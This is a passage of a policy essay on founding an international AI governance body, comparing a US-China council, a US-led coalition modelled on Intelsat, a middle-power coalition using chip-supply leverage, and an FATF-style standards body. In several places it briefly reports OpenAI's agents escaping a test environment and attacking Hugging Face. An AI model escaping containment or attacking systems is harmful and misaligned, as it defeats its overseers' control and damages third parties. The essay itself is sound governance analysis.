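Companies join in all four cases, but they follow the rules only when membership is valuable and someone checks. Responsible Care in its first years resembled the top left of the table, because membership improved a company's image and nobody verified compliance. INPO resembles the bottom right, because a utility could hardly run a reactor without the insurance tied to membership, and experienced inspectors checked its plants. Adding audits to a programme that offers only a good image is not enough, since a company loses little if it is expelled. Making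 membership valuable without checks may be worse, because it gives companies with poor controls a stronger reason to join.

The small number of nuclear utilities helped INPO, and there are also few AI companies at the frontier. AI companies may also share a reputation, since voters who read about OpenAI's agents attacking another company may want rules for all developers. But nuclear utilities faced little competition, so they could share their methods without losing customers. An AI company can lose its lead if it is delayed by a few months, and no law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI.

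Governments could create some of the missing pressure. A law that made the leading developers share the cost of a major AI accident would give each of them a reason to inspect the others. Insurers or large cloud companies could refuse to serve developers that fail an audit, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon would then be judging their own competitors. The simplest measure would let the Accord's auditors report serious failures directly to a regulator, much as INPO has taken its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The companies would also need a common standard, or the weakest developer could look for the most lenient auditor.

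Chinese companies are unlikely to accept an auditor that answers to the US government, but they might exchange information about accidents. Western and Soviet nuclear operators agreed to do this during the Cold War, when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster. The US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations still collects and shares operating data through it. A similar exchange between AI developers could start with incidents in which a model escaped its test environment, since the companies could describe what went wrong without revealing how they trained the model.

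## Who should go first: four founding designs for an AI body

AI companies can exchange incident reports among themselves, but a body that binds them needs governments. People who want such a body disagree about which governments should start it, and four proposals cover most of their positions.

| Who starts | What would bring in others | Who pays | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Access to AI chips, and pressure from both powers | The two founders, and any state they add to the council | They never agree, or one blocks an inspection of itself |
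| The United States and close allies | Access to American models | Members, according to use, if they copy Intelsat | Washington withdraws the access |
| Middle powers | Access to their joint market, and their chip supplies | Governments that pool their testing budgets | Members give way under pressure |
| Any willing states, through a standards body | Members trade AI technology only with certified states | Probably members, for a small secretariat | States pass rules and do not enforce them |

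### The United States and China first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, fears that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt development until the danger has passed, possibly for decades. The main limits are:

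- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit for R1, a model it released in January 2025.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The United States and China may place auditors inside the riskiest organisations.

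The institute included the research ban because better methods would otherwise make the limits on chips ineffective. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a job that needs 16 H100s today would need fewer than two after two years, and inspectors would have to track individual chips.

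The United States and China govern the agreement through an executive council that decides by consensus. Each country can veto decisions made by the technical body under the council, which tracks chips and checks how their owners use them. In an emergency, the technical body's director can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Only council members pay dues. The earlier estimate for a body that inspects laboratories was roughly $300 million a year, which would be $150 million for each founder if they split the bill equally. Tracking every cluster of more than 16 chips would surely cost more.

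The institute estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause might last a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up. The founders would therefore need nearly every other country to join. They would offer members security and supervised access to AI chips, and deny large clusters to states that stayed out. If export controls and sanctions failed, the founders could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

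The draft's rules on surprise inspections have a serious flaw. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the council has agreed by consensus. Since both founders are on the council, either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

A more immediate problem is that neither government wants the agreement, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs admits. AI Frontiers also argues that the obstacle is more political than technical. According to the institute, governments fear dependence and armed forces fear surprise, so neither will readily restrain a technology they associate with survival. The institute suggests starting with small confidence-building steps. The hotline that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could be one, though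 it falls far short of a joint council.

Other countries might also resist, because they would live under rules they had no vote on, written by the two states they already worry about most. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* describes collusion between Trump, Putin and Xi as a new threat to middle powers. Many middle powers would see joint American and Chinese control of the world's AI chips as the same kind of collusion.

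### An American coalition first

At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. Amodei wanted it to cover access to frontier models, a trade framework excluding China for chips and components, and joint responses to risks such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum on testing standards. Canada was receptive, but the lunch produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

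Access to American models would be the main attraction for allies. Five days earlier, the American order against foreign users of Anthropic's newest models had taken effect. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the French president used the summit to explore access through "trusted partners". The leaders discussed such a scheme, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The allies were also hedging. The G7 Research Group took the guest list as a sign that the other members wanted technology of their own, and executives from France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were at the lunch. On the same day, Quartz (2026) reported, China's foreign minister called for an AI organisation open to every country.

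The United States has led a founding like this before, when it set up Intelsat with allies in 1964. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites, and William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built the network alone, but it worked with others because it needed ground stations abroad and wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries.

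The United States negotiated only with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Talks at the UN would have been slower, and developing countries were likely to demand one vote per state. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and bargained for the best terms they could get. This is a good example of what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. The governments signed interim agreements two years after Congress passed the necessary law, and agreed to negotiate permanent ones later.

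| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Permanent agreements, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
| Members that joined later | At most 17% of votes in total | Votes according to use |
| Manager | COMSAT, a private American company set up by law | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed, after a set procedure |

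Members contributed capital and paid fees for use. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. Votes depended on each country's expected use, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They included long domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the American mainland, which increased the American share.

Even with 60.1% of the votes, the United States could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If members had not agreed on budgets, contracts or launches after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Those three countries could supply that without Europe, so the Europeans could only delay such decisions. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

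Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969. The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. The United States had willingly traded later influence for speed and early control because everyone expected its lead to shrink. An American government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise to renegotiate.

Intelsat's formula would also need changing, because if votes followed shares of AI compute and China stayed out, the United States would start with about 80% of the votes. MacAskill's later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, gives it 52%. Under that plan, a small group of democracies would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. They would also ban frontier training outside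 the project. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from this monopoly and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) agree that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a system of inspections, but might reduce national sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which would be more feasible. In a comment on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, an online post of the Forethought study, one reader objects that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, for a project with many member countries to keep the technology from spreading.

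Intelsat is a better precedent for sharing a technology than for restraining one. It gave its members a service they wanted and could not build. A coalition that shared American models would attract allies in the same way, but it would not make any developer more careful. Rules on development would need a US government willing to bind its own companies.

The attraction is also fragile, since Washington could cut off access again. Intelsat's voting rules suggest requiring the United States to get some allies' support before suspending members' access. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the allies have more to bargain with now than in 1964, because the United States needs Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines for AI but needed no comparable foreign technology for satellites.

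### Middle powers first

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to use that bargaining strength without waiting for the United States. In an October commentary for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. These countries would require pre-release tests and independent audits before admitting AI companies to their combined market. They would also share testing facilities, build a common incident-reporting system, and agree on limits for frontier AI in time for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

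Membership is an obvious difficulty. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not on the launch list of the Nordic call, and Brazil has signed up to China's WAICO. The Hindustan Times article calls middle powers a "disparate bunch" and says the response to Mark Carney's January 2026 Davos appeal for unity has been patchy. It adds that governments in Brazil, South Africa or India are not sure who appointed Canada to lead. Britain did not sign the Nordic call either, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised British leadership on a global AI agreement, and that Britain chairs the G20 next year.

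Withholding chipmaking supplies probably puts more pressure on a company than closing markets to it, because it can give up customers in Brazil more easily than memory chips. In a December 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Robert Trager of Oxford University lists what several countries could withhold. The table adds Taiwan's fabrication of finished chips and includes estimates of how quickly each cut-off would take effect.

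| Supply | Source | When a cut-off would take effect | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication of leading AI chips | Taiwan | Within months | TSMC's plants in Arizona, and Taiwan's need for American protection |
| Memory | South Korea | Within months | Micron, an American producer |
| Materials for making chips | Japan and Taiwan | Once factories had used up their stocks | Stockpiles and new suppliers |
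| Lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | Netherlands | Over several years, because factories would keep the machines they have | American parts in the machines |
| Advanced optical equipment | Germany | Over several years | Existing machines already contain it |

None of these measures would switch off computers that already work. Suppose American companies triple their computing power every year and better methods triple what they can do with each chip, so their effective computing power grows ninefold a year. If all foreign supplies stopped, only the better methods would be left, and growth would fall to threefold. The companies would then take two years to make the progress they would otherwise make in one. That would be a considerable slowdown, which no country could cause alone.

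The threat would work once at most. Countries that carried it out would push the United States to replace them as suppliers, though new chip factories take several years to build. The leverage will last perhaps three to five years, and less for memory than for lithography. It is already weaker against China, because the Netherlands has never allowed exports of its most advanced lithography machines there and Chinese companies have spent years developing substitutes.

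Rapid progress in AI could end the allies' leverage sooner. Forethought considers a bargain in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps sharing its best models. It warns that the United States might break the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed allies. As a safeguard, Forethought suggests letting the allies install kill switches on American data centres, but no American president is likely to accept that.

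The suppliers are themselves exposed to pressure. China has restricted sales of critical minerals to Japan in a dispute over Taiwan, and South Korea and Taiwan both rely on American protection. Of the five suppliers, only the Netherlands and Germany signed the Nordic call at its launch. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

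In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht says it is unrealistic for middle powers to seek leverage over frontier development. He wants safety campaigners in these countries to work on how their own societies use AI. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he proposes that these countries build data centres quickly and rent them to American companies, on the condition that any model on sale in the United States is also on sale in the host country. This would suit the companies, which are short of computing power, but they could not keep this promise if their government issued another order like the one in June.

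Officials and advisers who favour a coalition share some of these doubts. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that a policy adviser at an Ottawa meeting said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser argued for a coalition because Canada lacks the chips to be taken seriously alone. Another speaker had met employees of leading American laboratories who wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* recommends a modest joint effort that keeps middle powers' options open and avoids confrontation with the United States or China.

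The threat to cut off supplies is therefore most useful when the demand is limited. Dutch and South Korean leaders would be very unlikely to risk a trade war to stop American companies from training models. But they might make further sales conditional on outside testing that several of those companies already accept, and Washington would have less reason to retaliate.

### A standards body that certifies states

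Trager's essay proposes a smaller institution that governments could create by declaration at a summit, probably within months. It would not inspect companies. It would set safety standards, judge whether each country had put them into its own law, and certify those that had. Members would then limit their trade in AI with the rest:

1. They could refuse AI products and services from companies whose supply chains ran through badly regulated countries.
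2. They could refuse to sell such countries advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models.

The standards could forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, require outside evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and if people can stop the process. The body would revise the standards quickly. Trager's model is the Financial Action Task Force, which adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Its blacklist works through banks.

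Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had already suggested certifying countries in this way, using the same task force and the international aviation and shipping organisations as models. In their version, a country might have to apply the import and export limits to keep its own certificate, which is a clever way to discourage members from trading with uncertified countries. Their plan dealt with civilian AI, and they expected rules to follow as governments came to agree on the risks. The 2026 essay is more urgent, mainly because of the escape of OpenAI's agents, and more specific about what the rules should forbid.

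The body would be cheap because it could check a country's rules by reading them. Trager points out that nobody needs to visit California to find out whether the United States has rules on incident reports. Checking whether companies obey the rules is harder, and for that he suggests using data from cloud providers and agreements under which developers share information directly. An AI body would soon need to examine how well laws worked in practice, as the money-laundering task force does.

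Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. The task force offers only limited support for this, because the United States helped found it. If the United States stayed out of an AI body and failed its standards, members would have to stop buying American AI services or stop selling it chipmaking equipment. That would take as much resolve as the middle-power coalition would need, though members could start with a warning by putting the United States on a grey list.

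Open-weight models are another gap. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* suggests a partial answer for the American market. Cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to make sure foreign open models had passed safety tests before hosting them. Determined users could still find copies elsewhere, but most businesses would probably use a certified version.

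### How AI compares with the precedents

Two states hold more than 80% of the world's AI compute, which makes it harder to start an AI body without them. Kyoto's supporters could make up for the American absence with Russia, but no group of other countries can replace the two states' share of compute. A treaty that both states wanted would be simpler to start than most, since it would need only two signatures.

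The small number of AI companies makes it easier to found a body without all of them. A few developers can sign a declaration without their government, as some did in Paris, and inspectors would have few offices to visit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to interview.

It also helps if only a few countries supply something essential and those countries are among the founders. The League of Nations could not stop outsiders from selling oil to Italy, but nobody outside the Netherlands sells lithography machines as advanced as the Dutch ones.

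Secrecy makes a partial founding harder, because outsiders cannot detect a training run as they can a nuclear test.

The speed of AI development strengthens the case for a small group that starts with an interim agreement, as Intelsat's founders did, because large conferences take years. But it also makes delays in joining much more harmful. South Korea joined the ozone treaty five years after the founders signed it, and the delay did limited harm. If the computing needed for a given AI ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years, and many more developers could by then build what the founders had set out to control.

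Open weights make oversight harder, and the earlier bodies faced nothing quite like them. Every exported refrigerator containing CFCs had to pass through customs, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, people in other countries can download and copy them.

AI's military value is probably the greatest obstacle to limiting its development. Satellites also had military uses, but armed forces built separate classified systems and left Intelsat to run a civilian one. AI is harder to divide, because a model that finds faults in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. For this reason, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest keeping an AI project to a few trusted allies, possibly only the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would make sharing easier but would not address the rivalry with China.

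These comparisons favour letting middle powers go first only on standards. They could create Trager's body by declaration at the Geneva summit, certify what they can check, and let the United States and China join on equal terms. Limits on training should wait until both countries take part, and of the four designs, only the proposed American and Chinese council could stop both countries' developers at once.

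### The case for using existing laws

Some critics doubt that governments should create an AI body at all. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the UN should update its existing institutions, because AI raises different problems in different fields and a single agency is unlikely to handle them all well.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, was just as doubtful about large negotiations. She said agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

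Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to how people describe the danger of AI. Its writers have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe and claim no special knowledge of AI. They see little evidence that OpenAI's agents acted of their own volition when they attacked Hugging Face. They accept that such software can still do terrible damage, but they expect the necessary measures to be more readily available and less sweeping than those who warn of catastrophe suppose.

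The strongest argument for enforcing existing law is speed. The European Commission questioned more than 30 AI companies within a month of gaining its enforcement powers, while the Nordic call's supporters were still asking states to explore creating an institution. Courts and regulators can also act against a company without first persuading its home government to sign an agreement.

Existing law is much weaker where the main developers work, since the White House Accord is voluntary. Trager's proposed body would narrow this gap without replacing national regulators, because it would depend on them to enforce its standards. Governments could begin enforcing existing laws now and agree on common standards later. The first cases would show them which rules companies obey.
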